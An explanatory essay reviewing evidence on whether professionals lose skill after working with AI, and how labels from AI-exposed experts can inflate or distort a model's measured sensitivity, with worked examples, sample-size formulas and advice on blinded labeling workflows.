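Some researchers expect working with AI to improve professionals' skills. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which endoscopists' detection without AI held steady, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years whatever equipment they use. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently, but the study had only six endoscopists.

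Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) argue in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* that doctors learn a little from each AI suggestion they have to confirm or override, and that automation frees time for harder work, as the calculator did for mathematicians. They consider deskilling a legitimate concern only once a machine performs a whole task alone. The Polish result casts doubt on that last claim, because the AI assisted those endoscopists rather than replacing them. Oettl and colleagues' example of learning is a group of radiology residents whose chest x-ray scores agreed 22% better with an AI tool, but the residents were using the tool at the time, so this is not evidence about their unaided performance.

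The evidence that AI saves time is stronger. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 participants. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with it, compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists might become better labelers if they spent the saved hours on difficult scans, but they might also just read fewer scans. The savings can be small in documentation. Oettl and colleagues cite a trial in which one AI scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% and another made no significant difference.

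Experiments with learners suggest that AI use could either raise or lower unaided skill. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, defines the change in skill as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, a person's unassisted capability after a period of AI use minus their unassisted capability before it, and collects the trials that come close to measuring it. In one trial, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, unaided performance fell by about 0.42 standard deviations. A chatbot that gave high-school students answers raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints caused no detectable harm.

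People who asked for explanations tended to keep or gain skill, while people who asked for solutions tended to do worse. They chose how to use the AI, though, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between them. Nearly all were also still learning the task, which makes these trials weak evidence about a radiologist with twenty years' practice. Sánchez classes the evidence that experienced doctors lose skill as a "signal", his term for a finding from a single study or from designs open to confounding. That seems right. His nine main studies do not include the Norwegian trial, which is another reason not to put it more strongly. A developer therefore can't assume that a labeler has either lost or kept her skill.

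### Doing a task and judging an answer

It might not matter if labelers can no longer do the task unaided, as long as they can still recognise a right answer, which is often easier than producing one. An endoscopist who would have missed a flat polyp may see at once that a box around it is correct.

The best evidence comes from programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 of them to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the skills a person needs to supervise an AI's code: finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts behind it. Shen and Tamkin deliberately left out writing code. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Scientific American, and the AI group had not finished the tasks significantly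 faster.

The gap in quiz scores between programmers with and without AI was widest on finding errors and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the programmers without AI running into more errors and having to fix them. Four participants who kept asking the AI to debug or verify their code averaged 24% on the quiz. Two who let it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood averaged 86%, but these groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

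The programmers who used AI ended up worse at judging code, at least with new material. The experiment lasted about an hour and tested learning, not the loss of an old skill, and Shen and Tamkin had not planned in advance to compare question types. Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, although Anthropic, the AI company where the work was done, describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

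Whether medical labelers can still work unaided may depend on the kind of error they need to catch. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) argue in an opinion piece, *Deskilling dilemma*, that trainees who learn with prompts do well with them but struggle without them, and that exams should therefore balance recognising information with generating it. A false alarm prompts the labeler with a box on the screen to accept or reject, but nothing on the screen marks a polyp the model missed. A labeler who had kept only the ability to recognise would therefore correct the model's false alarms but not its omissions.

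Some evidence suggests that the ability to find what an AI missed and the ability to judge what it proposed may not be entirely separate. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages caught omissions about as well as other mistakes, but nobody had measured their unaided skill. No known study has taken professionals who had lost a skill and tested separately whether they could still recognise a correct answer. Until one does, it is safer to assume that a labeler who can't find a polyp also can't confirm that a frame has none. A test can score the two abilities separately by having labelers search unmarked cases first and then judge a set of proposed answers, some of them wrong.

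### What a useful test contains

The correct answers have to come from sources such as pathology, later follow-up or bugs planted in code, because the labelers' colleagues may have stopped noticing the same lesions. Archived cases from before the AI are particularly useful because they often include the original doctor's reading, which shows what an unaided reader could find at the time.

Keeping AI out of the test is difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants in the group without AI used it anyway. They explicitly warned the next group, and about 25% still did. The problem went away only when they moved to a platform where they could record participants' screens. Fan describes a learning platform where scores on supervised tests fell after ChatGPT's release while scores on unsupervised tests rose. So a developer who emails labelers a test to do at home could record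 an improvement while the labelers' skill declines. The archived cases used in the test may also contain AI output, such as a box saved with the image or a sentence in the report. Someone has to remove it, because a visible suggestion can sway even a skilled reader.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI. Users whose practice looked more AI-reliant generally gained skill more slowly, except for those who appeared on the rosters of two elite contests. The paper proposes that supervised contests without AI admit people who use it to complement their practice and screen out people who use it as a substitute, even though both groups may produce identical work with AI. These findings are correlations, but a labeling team could apply the same idea with an unaided entry test.

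The first test should ideally take place before labelers start using AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) demonstrates the basic design in an experiment where participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option to request its help, then without it again. Those who requested help did worse once it was gone. With only the second test, a developer can't tell a labeler who has lost a skill from one who never had it. Both produce unreliable labels, but the labeler who lost the skill may need a refresher, while the other may need full training.

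The test also has to measure only the skill in question. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, only 60% of the programmers without AI finished in time, and several of the others didn't because they struggled with general Python syntax unrelated to Trio. A radiologist could similarly fail because the viewing software is unfamiliar. In another of the pilots, participants worked out answers by scrolling between questions.

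The developer should fix the pass mark before anyone takes the test, because a developer short of labelers will be tempted to set it low enough for enough of them to pass. A natural basis for the mark is how readers scored on the same cases before the AI was introduced. Chance will still affect whether labelers near the mark pass. Suppose the test has 50 polyps and the pass mark is 35, or 70%. A labeler who would find 75% of such polyps in the long run has a 16% chance of failing, and one who would find 65% has a 28% chance of passing. The developer should therefore also set the rule for retesting borderline labelers in advance.

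The developer can mix some of the test cases into ordinary labeling work to catch inattention as well as lost skill. Labelers should know that this happens, but not which cases are tests.

### Why a stable average can hide a loss

A labeler can become much less useful while their overall score stays the same. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 confirmed polyps, the current model finds 900.

| | Polyps in the test | Labeler finds, before using AI | Labeler finds, after a year with AI |
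|---|---|---|---|
| Model finds the polyp | 900 | 765 | 800 |
| Model misses the polyp | 100 | 60 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 825 | 825 |

The labeler's average is 82.5% both times, but she used to catch 60% of the polyps the model missed and now catches 25%. Together, she and the model used to find 960 of the polyps, and now they find 925. Labels add most where the model is wrong. Her label only confirms a polyp the model has already found, but when the model misses one, her label may be the only way to expose the miss in a test or train the next version to avoid it.

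A doctor who sees thousands of the AI's green boxes may get better at spotting the kinds of polyp that get boxes, and has less reason to look for the rest. Nobody has shown that this happens to doctors, but it is a plausible result of the learning that Oettl and colleagues describe. If it does happen, the same doctor could gain skill at finding some polyps and lose skill at finding others, so both sides of the deskilling debate could be right about that doctor.

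The test therefore needs enough cases that the current model gets wrong, with a separate score and pass mark for them. The developer can find these cases by running the model on cases with known answers and keeping the misses and false alarms. This has to be repeated whenever the model changes. Comparing the labelers with the model on these cases would be unfair, since each case was chosen because the model got it wrong.

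Such cases are scarce. In screening, one source is interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Sánchez reports 1.55 per 1,000 participants in the AI arm of the MASAI trial, or about 80 among some 53,000 women. Some of those cancers were not visible on the original scan.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to find out whether its endoscopists have slipped as much as the Polish ones. The usual formula for comparing two percentages is:

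n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cases in each period, and p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates before and after. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a change when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%:

n = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820

To detect a fall of three points, to 25.4%, the hospital needs about 3,400 colonoscopies in each period. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

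The formula treats every case as independent, but results from the same doctor tend to be similar, since a careful doctor finds more in every case. The number it gives must therefore be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per doctor and ρ is the within-doctor correlation. With 50 cases per doctor and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98.

| Fall to detect | Cases per period if all are independent | Cases per period with 50 per doctor and ρ = 0.02 | Doctors per period |
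|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% to 22.4% | about 820 | about 1,630 | 33 |
| 28.4% to 25.4% | about 3,400 | about 6,800 | 136 |

The doubling applies in full when different doctors take part in the two periods. If the same doctors take part in both, stable differences between them cancel out, and the increase depends mainly on how much the change varies from doctor to doctor. In Poland, the change seems to have varied quite a lot.

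By this standard, both colonoscopy studies were small. The Polish study had 795 and 648 cases, with no sample size calculated in advance. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 colonoscopies per phase would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, but the formula gives about 1,370 per phase. Their experienced group had 1,075 colonoscopies before the AI and 1,045 after it, which is too few to exclude a fall of three points.

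Routine detection rates are of little use for judging one person. If a doctor performs 50 colonoscopies in each period, the margin of error on the change in her detection rate is about 17 percentage points, nearly three times the fall in the Polish study.

A curated test is much more efficient than a random sample because every case can be one where the model missed something. To detect a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of the model's misses that labelers catch, a developer needs about 170 such cases per round. If the model misses one polyp in ten, a random sample would have to include about 1,700 polyps to supply them. If one labeler read all 170 cases in each round, the test could detect a fall of that size in her own performance. A developer who has only 80 cases can ask several labelers to read them all, which may show that the group has declined but not reliably which members have.

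## Collecting labels before the model's answer can shape them

Many labeling tools show the model's answer first to save time, so even a labeler who passes an unaided test can supply labels that partly copy the model. How much this distorts the labels seems to depend on whether the labeler is judging a suggestion or looking for something the model left out.

### What labelers stop adding

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied people annotating clinical notes, who marked each medical term and linked it to one of more than 400,000 concepts in a standard vocabulary. This takes medical knowledge, since "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student. The 18 participants, whom the paper calls clinicians, were four medical graduates and 14 third- or fourth-year medical students.

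In the second stage of the experiment, software had already marked 76% of the terms for most participants and proposed a concept for each, and 85% of those concepts were correct. Participants corrected most of the mistakes, and the median participant accepted only 17% of the wrong concepts. Some were harder to reject, such as "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, which the software proposed for a patient with a persistent cough and ten participants accepted.

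Participants with suggestions found a median of 58% of the terms that the software had not marked, compared with 74% for those without suggestions. Only three people worked without suggestions, so this comparison is weak on its own, but the participants' earlier results support it. Compared with a first stage in which nobody had suggestions, the share found fell by 12% on average among those who now had them and rose by 4% among those who didn't.

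The terms participants left out were the most useful for training the next model, but they did not notice the change. All of them said the pre-marked terms made the others easier to find. One wrote, "I made sure to double check if there were parts that were not annotated", but this person's share had dropped from 63% to 37%. The size of a person's drop was unrelated to their earlier performance, and the participant who accepted the most wrong concepts (58%) had scored above average in the first stage. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by hiring the labelers with the best unaided scores or by asking labelers whether the suggestions affect them.

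### Wrong suggestions in medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that was presented as coming from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

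| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were roughly half as accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment has no unaided score, and some of the gap may be because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read. The 11 inexperienced readers had been interpreting mammograms for an average of only five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Sánchez also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Radiologists might learn to distrust a real product that was wrong this often.

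In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI findings. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Long experience may protect against false alarms in some tasks, but nine readers are too few to establish this.

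A review for sonographers, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, describes similar effects in other specialties. Clinicians reading chest x-rays, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but misled them on hard cases. This is a particular problem for labeling because developers most need an expert's own opinion on hard cases.

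### Errors that remain when the AI is off

Hiding the AI's answer removes its immediate influence, but labelers may already have learned its mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this with an invented disease in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Participants diagnosed the disease from images of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most images but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

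In the third experiment, 197 people recruited online did the task both with and without the AI. Those who started with it misclassified 37% of the 40/60 images while it was on and 33% after it was switched off. Those who started without it misclassified only 7% at first, then 37% once they had its advice. Both groups made few errors on other images, so the participants had picked up one specific mistake rather than become worse at the task in general.

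People who had used the AI also seem to have applied its error to new cases. Vicente and Matute included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. On average, people who had used the AI classified 3.72 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.65 for people who had not.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the weakest claim in the chain, that people's errors come to coincide with the model's. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) later replicated the effect with a control group that never saw AI advice. With the AI off, people who had used it misclassified 24% of the critical images, compared with 6% in the control group. They evidently repeated the AI's mistakes despite knowing that it made some. More than 80% of those who had used the AI said they had noticed errors, and they estimated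 its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%.

One group had read a warning that AI systems can be biased and give wrong advice. With the AI off, its error rate was 15%, not significantly different from the rate in either of the other groups. With the AI on, the warning made almost no difference (32% errors with it and 35% without). A warning is easy to add, but a developer should not rely on it.

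None of these participants needed medical training, and the whole 2026 task took about 13 minutes, so the experiments can't show whether a radiologist who has used a product for years would keep repeating its errors weeks after giving it up. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* provides some indirect support from research with physicians, who received an AI's incorrect classification of which patients were highly sensitive to a treatment. They then saw patient outcomes showing that the treatment worked equally well for everyone or, in a second experiment, didn't work at all. Most still judged it more effective for the patients the AI had called sensitive.

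People can also learn from a model that isn't yet guiding care. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a nurse practitioner at the children's hospital who cared for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. During a silent trial, in which researchers ran a model on current patients without using it in their care, she began to predict its results. Over three years, the share of these children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers called this "induced belief revision" and linked it to collecting and labeling data.

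The change may well have been good for the children. But if she later labelled cases to test that model, her labels would not be fully independent of it, even if she could not see its output at the time.

### Labels that arrive without a history

Electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, raised this problem long before current AI. Many machines print a computer's interpretation with the recording, and a physician then confirms or corrects it. A hospital can build up a large archive of these confirmed readings, which may look like ready-made expert labels for a newer model.

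A physician's diagnosis is an assisted label if the physician saw the computer's printed interpretation of the recording first. If the archive stores only the final reading, a developer can't tell which diagnoses the physician would have made alone. If it also stores the computer's draft, the developer can count the corrections, but an unchanged draft could mean either that the physician read the recording carefully and agreed or that they barely looked at it. The developer would have to ask other physicians to read a random sample of the recordings without the draft. The share of unchanged drafts they disagree with would show roughly how much the archive depends on the software, although these physicians may also have spent their careers working with the same printouts.

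Labelers may also use AI without telling the developer, and Kolt and colleagues note that AI-generated content remains difficult to detect. Labels are probably even harder to check than prose, because a "yes" or a box around a polyp has no writing style to examine. A warning was not enough to prevent AI use in Shen and Tamkin's pilots, so developers can have labelers work on a monitored platform for important test sets. They can also ask labelers whether they used AI, without cutting the pay of those who say they did.

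### Reading first and seeing the AI second

A developer can collect an expert's own answer and still benefit from the AI by separating the two in time:

1. Show the labeler the case without any AI output.
2. Lock the labeler's answer, together with the time and their stated confidence.
3. Show the AI's answer, which the model must have produced without seeing the labeler's.
4. Save any change as a second answer, with a reason, and keep the first.
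5. Store the labeler's past exposure with the label: which AI products they have used for this task, in which versions, for how long and how recently.

For studies comparing AI judges with clinicians, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians make their first ratings without seeing the judge's score or one another's ratings. The team should keep these original ratings and decide in advance how to resolve disagreements. They also recommend reporting the source of each label, the raters' qualifications and whether the raters were blinded. Recording raters' past exposure to AI goes beyond these recommendations, but Vicente and Matute's results are a good reason to do it.

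Reading a case before seeing the AI's answer may also make doctors better at catching the AI's mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* concludes that this ability depends on doctors thinking for themselves first.

The labeler's answer can also shape the model's if the model has access to it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians worked with an AI on diagnoses, and researchers checked a sample of 58 cases. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had access to them, compared with 3% when it answered independently. A developer who mistook the 48% for independent agreement would trust the labels far too much.

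Independent readings also reveal disagreements that might stay hidden if every reader saw the same AI suggestion first. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. The developer needs to know that the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose opinion was used as the standard.

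Showing labelers the AI's output after their first answer prompts them to reconsider the cases where they disagree with it, but not those where both made the same error. The revised labels may be more accurate overall and still make the model look better than it is. The developer should therefore score the model against the first answers, and have someone else review a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements.

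### When assisted labels are good enough

Suggestions from a model can make labeling faster and more accurate. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, had 54 crowd workers sort customer messages into 21 categories. Those who saw a model's suggestions were 6% more accurate and also faster. The weaker of the two models ranked the correct category first for 44% of messages and the stronger for 59%. Workers did about equally well with either, so they apparently did not just accept the top suggestion.

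In that task, unlike Levy and colleagues', every message had exactly one category, so the workers had nothing to search for and could not overlook an item the model had missed. Both experiments suggest that people handle a list of candidate answers fairly well. In the first stage of Levy and colleagues' study, participants chose the text themselves and then saw ten possible concepts. When none was correct, they usually searched further. They did so less often when they had reason to expect a correct answer on the list, which could become a problem as models improve.

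The time saved depends on how often the suggestions are right. Levy and colleagues' participants, when labeling terms that the software had already marked, took about two seconds less per term than people working from scratch if the suggested concept was correct, but about five seconds more if it was wrong. On these rough figures, the suggestions would stop saving time once about 29% of them were wrong.

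Software can help labellers without revealing an answer. *LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that warns people who map sidewalk obstacles when they are probably making a mistake. In an experiment with 34 newcomers, it raised precision, the share of their labels that were correct, by 19.2% without slowing them down. Precision doesn't count the obstacles that people never labelled, so the system may not help with omissions.

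Assisted labels are reasonable for training if the labeler chooses from a complete list of options and a sample of unaided labels shows that assistance doesn't add errors where the model is weak. For search tasks, Levy and colleagues propose that one person annotate without suggestions, and that a second person then add anything the first missed but the software found. This should recover much of the software's benefit without narrowing the first person's search.

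AI-assisted labels are safe to use in a test set only if something else, such as a biopsy, establishes the correct answer. Using a different model for the suggestions is only a partial fix, because two models can make the same mistakes. Test sets are usually much smaller than training sets, so a developer who can collect only some labels without AI help should use them for the test set.

### Separating lasting effects from momentary influence

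When labelers who use AI make more errors, a two-by-two design can show whether the suggestion on the screen misled them or their own judgment has changed. It compares labelers with high and low past exposure, each with the AI shown and hidden. Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiment supplies three of the four results, as error rates on the images the AI always got wrong:

| Past exposure to the AI | AI hidden | AI shown |
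|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 37% |
| Recent | 33% | Not tested |

The difference between the rows with the AI hidden, 26 percentage points, is the lasting effect of exposure. The difference across the top row, 30 points, is the momentary influence on people new to the AI. The missing result would show whether exposure also makes people more likely to follow the next suggestion:

change in susceptibility = (high exposure, shown − high exposure, hidden) − (low exposure, shown − low exposure, hidden)

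Participants made more errors in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first. The model's answers may have shaped their labels, though participants could also have been getting tired.

To run this with radiologists, a developer needs two sets of scans of similar difficulty with known answers, including many that the AI gets wrong. Each radiologist reads one set with the AI hidden, then the other with it shown. The developer randomly chooses which set each radiologist reads first. The hidden reading has to come first because the other order would expose the low-exposure group to the AI before their unaided reading. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, used this order with a six-week gap between readings. A gap helps readers forget particular scans but may not remove habits they have learned from an AI.

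Working doctors are rarely exposed to AI at random. Those who have used it for years may work at busier hospitals or see different patients, so a gap between them and other doctors may not be caused by the AI. Unaided scores from before the AI arrived would help rule out these other causes.

A lasting effect could be either lost skill or a learned mistake. Vicente and Matute could tell which it was because their participants still correctly classified the kinds of images the AI had got right. Radiologists can be tested the same way by scoring them separately on the scans the AI gets right and the scans it gets wrong. More errors on the scans it gets right point to lost skill, while more errors only on the scans it gets wrong suggest a learned mistake. False alarms are especially informative, because a radiologist who marks the same harmless shadow as the AI without seeing its answer has probably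 learned to make that mistake. A tumour that both miss is harder to interpret, since the radiologist may have learned to ignore such tumours or may have stopped searching carefully.

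## Calculating how shared errors distort a model's test score

Labelers who have picked up a model's mistakes, or stopped looking for what it misses, can distort its test score much more than labelers who make just as many mistakes unrelated to the model's.

### One model, three labelers

In this invented example, a test set contains 1,000 real lesions and a model finds 800 of them, so its true sensitivity is 80%. For simplicity, neither the model nor any labeler ever marks a lesion that isn't there. The developer has no biopsy results and scores the model against one labeler's marks.

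| | Real lesions | Skilled labeler marks | Less skilled but even labeler marks | Deskilled labeler marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model finds the lesion | 800 | 720 (90%) | 672 (84%) | 760 (95%) |
| Model misses the lesion | 200 | 180 (90%) | 168 (84%) | 80 (40%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 840 | 840 |
| Model's measured sensitivity | 80% (true) | 720/900 = 80% | 672/840 = 80% | 760/840 = 90.5% |

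The skilled labeler misses 100 lesions, but she misses the same share of the lesions the model finds as of those it misses, so the model's score is correct. If she found only half of each kind, the score would still be correct but less precise, because the test would include fewer lesions. The last two labelers each miss 160 lesions. For the deskilled one, 120 of those are lesions the model also misses. They drop out of the test, and the model's score rises by more than ten points.

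Errors can also lower the score, as with the endoscopist who leaves the easy polyps to the AI. If she marks 60% of the polyps the model finds and 90% of those it misses, the model scores 480/660, or 73%.

The deskilled labeler's misses have a correlation of 0.60 with the model's, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. That is high, and nobody appears to have measured the real correlation between professionals' misses and those of the AI they work with.

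People and models can also share errors for reasons unrelated to deskilling. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) describes a family of dental AI products that look for inflammation around the root of a tooth. The products' sensitivity was 92.3% against two people's readings of the same x-rays, but 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that two specialists read blind. The two evaluations covered different patients and only 60 and 339 teeth, so the reference standard may not explain the whole gap. But many of these lesions don't show up on an ordinary x-ray, so the labeler and the model both miss them, and hiding the model's answer from the labeler can't fix that.

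### What happens to a better model

Suppose the developer builds a new model that finds the same 800 lesions and 100 more. The deskilled labeler marked 40 of those 100. The table also includes a third model that copies her marks exactly.

| | Old model | Better model | Model that copies the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real lesions found | 800 | 900 | 840 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 84% |
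| Measured sensitivity | 90.5% | 800/840 = 95.2% | 100% |
| Apparent false alarms | 40 | 100 | 0 |

The better model's true gain of 10 points looks like less than 5. Its apparent false alarms rise from 40 to 100, although every one is a real lesion.

This could change which model the developer releases. Scored against the deskilled labeler's marks, the better model appears to find 40 more lesions than the old one but raise 60 more false alarms. A company that tolerates at most one extra false alarm per extra lesion would keep the old model. With the skilled labeler's marks, the same comparison would show 90 more lesions and 10 more false alarms. The copying model looks best on the deskilled labeler's marks, even though it misses 100 lesions that the better model finds. Retraining on those marks could make a model more like the copying model.

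Tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, have had a similar problem. The paper *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* analysed 623 patient samples and found that bacterial culture, the usual reference standard, missed some infections. When newer tests detected those infections, their correct results looked like false alarms.

### The general formula

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give a formula that also covers labelers who mark things that aren't there. It assumes that the labeler's errors are independent of the model's, both among cases with the condition and among cases without it:

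measured sensitivity = [p × Se × Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp′)] ÷ [p × Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp′)]

Here p is the share of cases with the condition, Se and Sp are the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se′ and Sp′ are the labeler's. The numerator is the share of cases that the model and the labeler both mark as positive, and the denominator is the share that the labeler marks as positive. If the labeler never raises a false alarm, Sp′ is 1 and the formula reduces to Se, the correct answer.

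A labeler's false alarms make a model look worse than it is if they are independent of the model's errors, especially when the condition is rare. In a test set of 10,000 cases, suppose 1,000 have a lesion and the model has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A labeler with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity labels 900 lesion cases and 450 healthy cases as positive. The model also flags 720 of those lesion cases but only about 22 of those healthy cases, so its measured sensitivity is 742/1,350, or 55%.

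When errors are shared, the term Se × Se′ fails. It stands for the probability that the model and the labeler both find a lesion, and multiplying the two sensitivities gives that probability only if they are independent. For the deskilled labeler the product is 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.672, but she and the model both find 0.760 of the lesions. The difference, 0.088, is the *covariance*. With no false alarms, the formula becomes:

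measured sensitivity = Se + covariance ÷ Se′ = 0.80 + 0.088 ÷ 0.84 = 0.905

A given covariance distorts the score more when the labeler finds fewer of the true cases. Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give an example that assumes blood culture never gives a false positive but detects only half of typhoid cases. Measured against the culture, a new test with a true sensitivity of 80% would score 80% if its errors were independent of the culture's, but 96% if the errors had a correlation of only 0.4.

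The term (1 − Sp)(1 − Sp′) fails in the same way if the labeler and the model mark the same harmless shadows. In the example with 10,000 cases, if the model's 450 false alarms were the same as the labeler's, its measured sensitivity would be 87% instead of 55%, although neither would make more or fewer errors. People may pick up both kinds of error from an AI. In their later experiments, Vicente and Matute found no significant difference in influence between an AI that raised false alarms and one that missed cases.

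### Why a majority vote doesn't help

A majority vote works well if each labeler is usually right and they err independently. Three skilled labelers who each find 90% of lesions would together find 97%. But three deskilled labelers would each find only 40% of the lesions the model misses. Because each is usually wrong about those lesions, a majority vote would find even fewer of them, 35%, while finding more than 99% of the lesions the model finds. This happens even if the labelers err independently within each of these two groups. The model's measured sensitivity would rise from 90.5% with one labeler to 91.9% with three and about 94% with nine.

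It works better to count a lesion if any of the three annotators marks it. This rule recovers 78% of the model's misses and lowers its score to 83.6%. But it also includes every annotator's false alarms, and it recovers none of the misses if all three learned from the same tool to overlook the same lesions.

The best measurements of shared errors in panels come from AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority answer of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately:

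effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With nine judges (n) and an average correlation between their errors (ρ) of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

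More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies that were right 91–93% of the time. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a separate panel of ten weaker judges, treating every vote as independent evidence produced a statistically significant winner between two sets of answers in up to 28% of comparisons where an analysis that allowed for shared errors did not.

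These results are about models, not doctors. Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that people who have worked with the same AI could develop a similar problem, but no known study has calculated how many effective votes a panel of such people has. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing labelers who have used different products or none.

### How high agreement can hide missed failures

Developers often cite high agreement as evidence that labels are good. Suppose the 1,000 lesions are spread over 20,000 cases, with at most one per case. The model and the skilled labeler disagree on 260 cases, so they agree on 98.7%. The model and the deskilled labeler disagree on 120, so they agree on 99.4%. Agreement is higher with the deskilled labeler because that labeler and the model miss 120 of the same lesions, compared with 20 for the skilled labeler and the model, and a lesion that both miss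 counts as agreement. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance, is also higher, at 0.92 compared with 0.84.

Agreement can be misleading even when the labels are perfect. In another version of their example with five unsafe notes among 100, Abou Mrad and colleagues compare two AI judges that each agree with clinicians on 95 notes. The first misses all five unsafe notes, while the second catches them all but raises five false alarms. Kappa is 0 for the first judge and 0.64 for the second, but Gwet's AC1, another common statistic, is slightly higher for the first (0.95 versus 0.94). Reports should therefore include the number of failures and the share detected.

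Having a better expert review only the cases where the old model and the deskilled labeler disagree does not correct the model's score, because nobody re-examines the 120 lesions that both missed. Suppose the expert is perfect and reviews all 120 disagreements, confirming 40 lesions that only the model found and 80 that only the labeler found. The model now scores 800/880, or 90.9%, which is slightly further from the truth than before. The review does show that the model's apparent false alarms were real lesions, which makes it useful for comparing the old model with the better one. Subtil and colleagues report that reviewing only the disagreements usually overstates accuracy, and that the FDA considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity.

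### Inferring the truth from several imperfect readers

Statisticians can estimate the truth from imperfect readings alone. The simplest method uses the overlap between what two readers find. If the model finds 800 lesions, the skilled labeler marks 900 and they share 720, the estimated total is 800 × 900 ÷ 720 = 1,000, which is correct. For the deskilled labeler, the same calculation gives 800 × 840 ÷ 760, or about 884. This implies that the model and the labeler both missed only about four of the same lesions, when they actually both missed 120.

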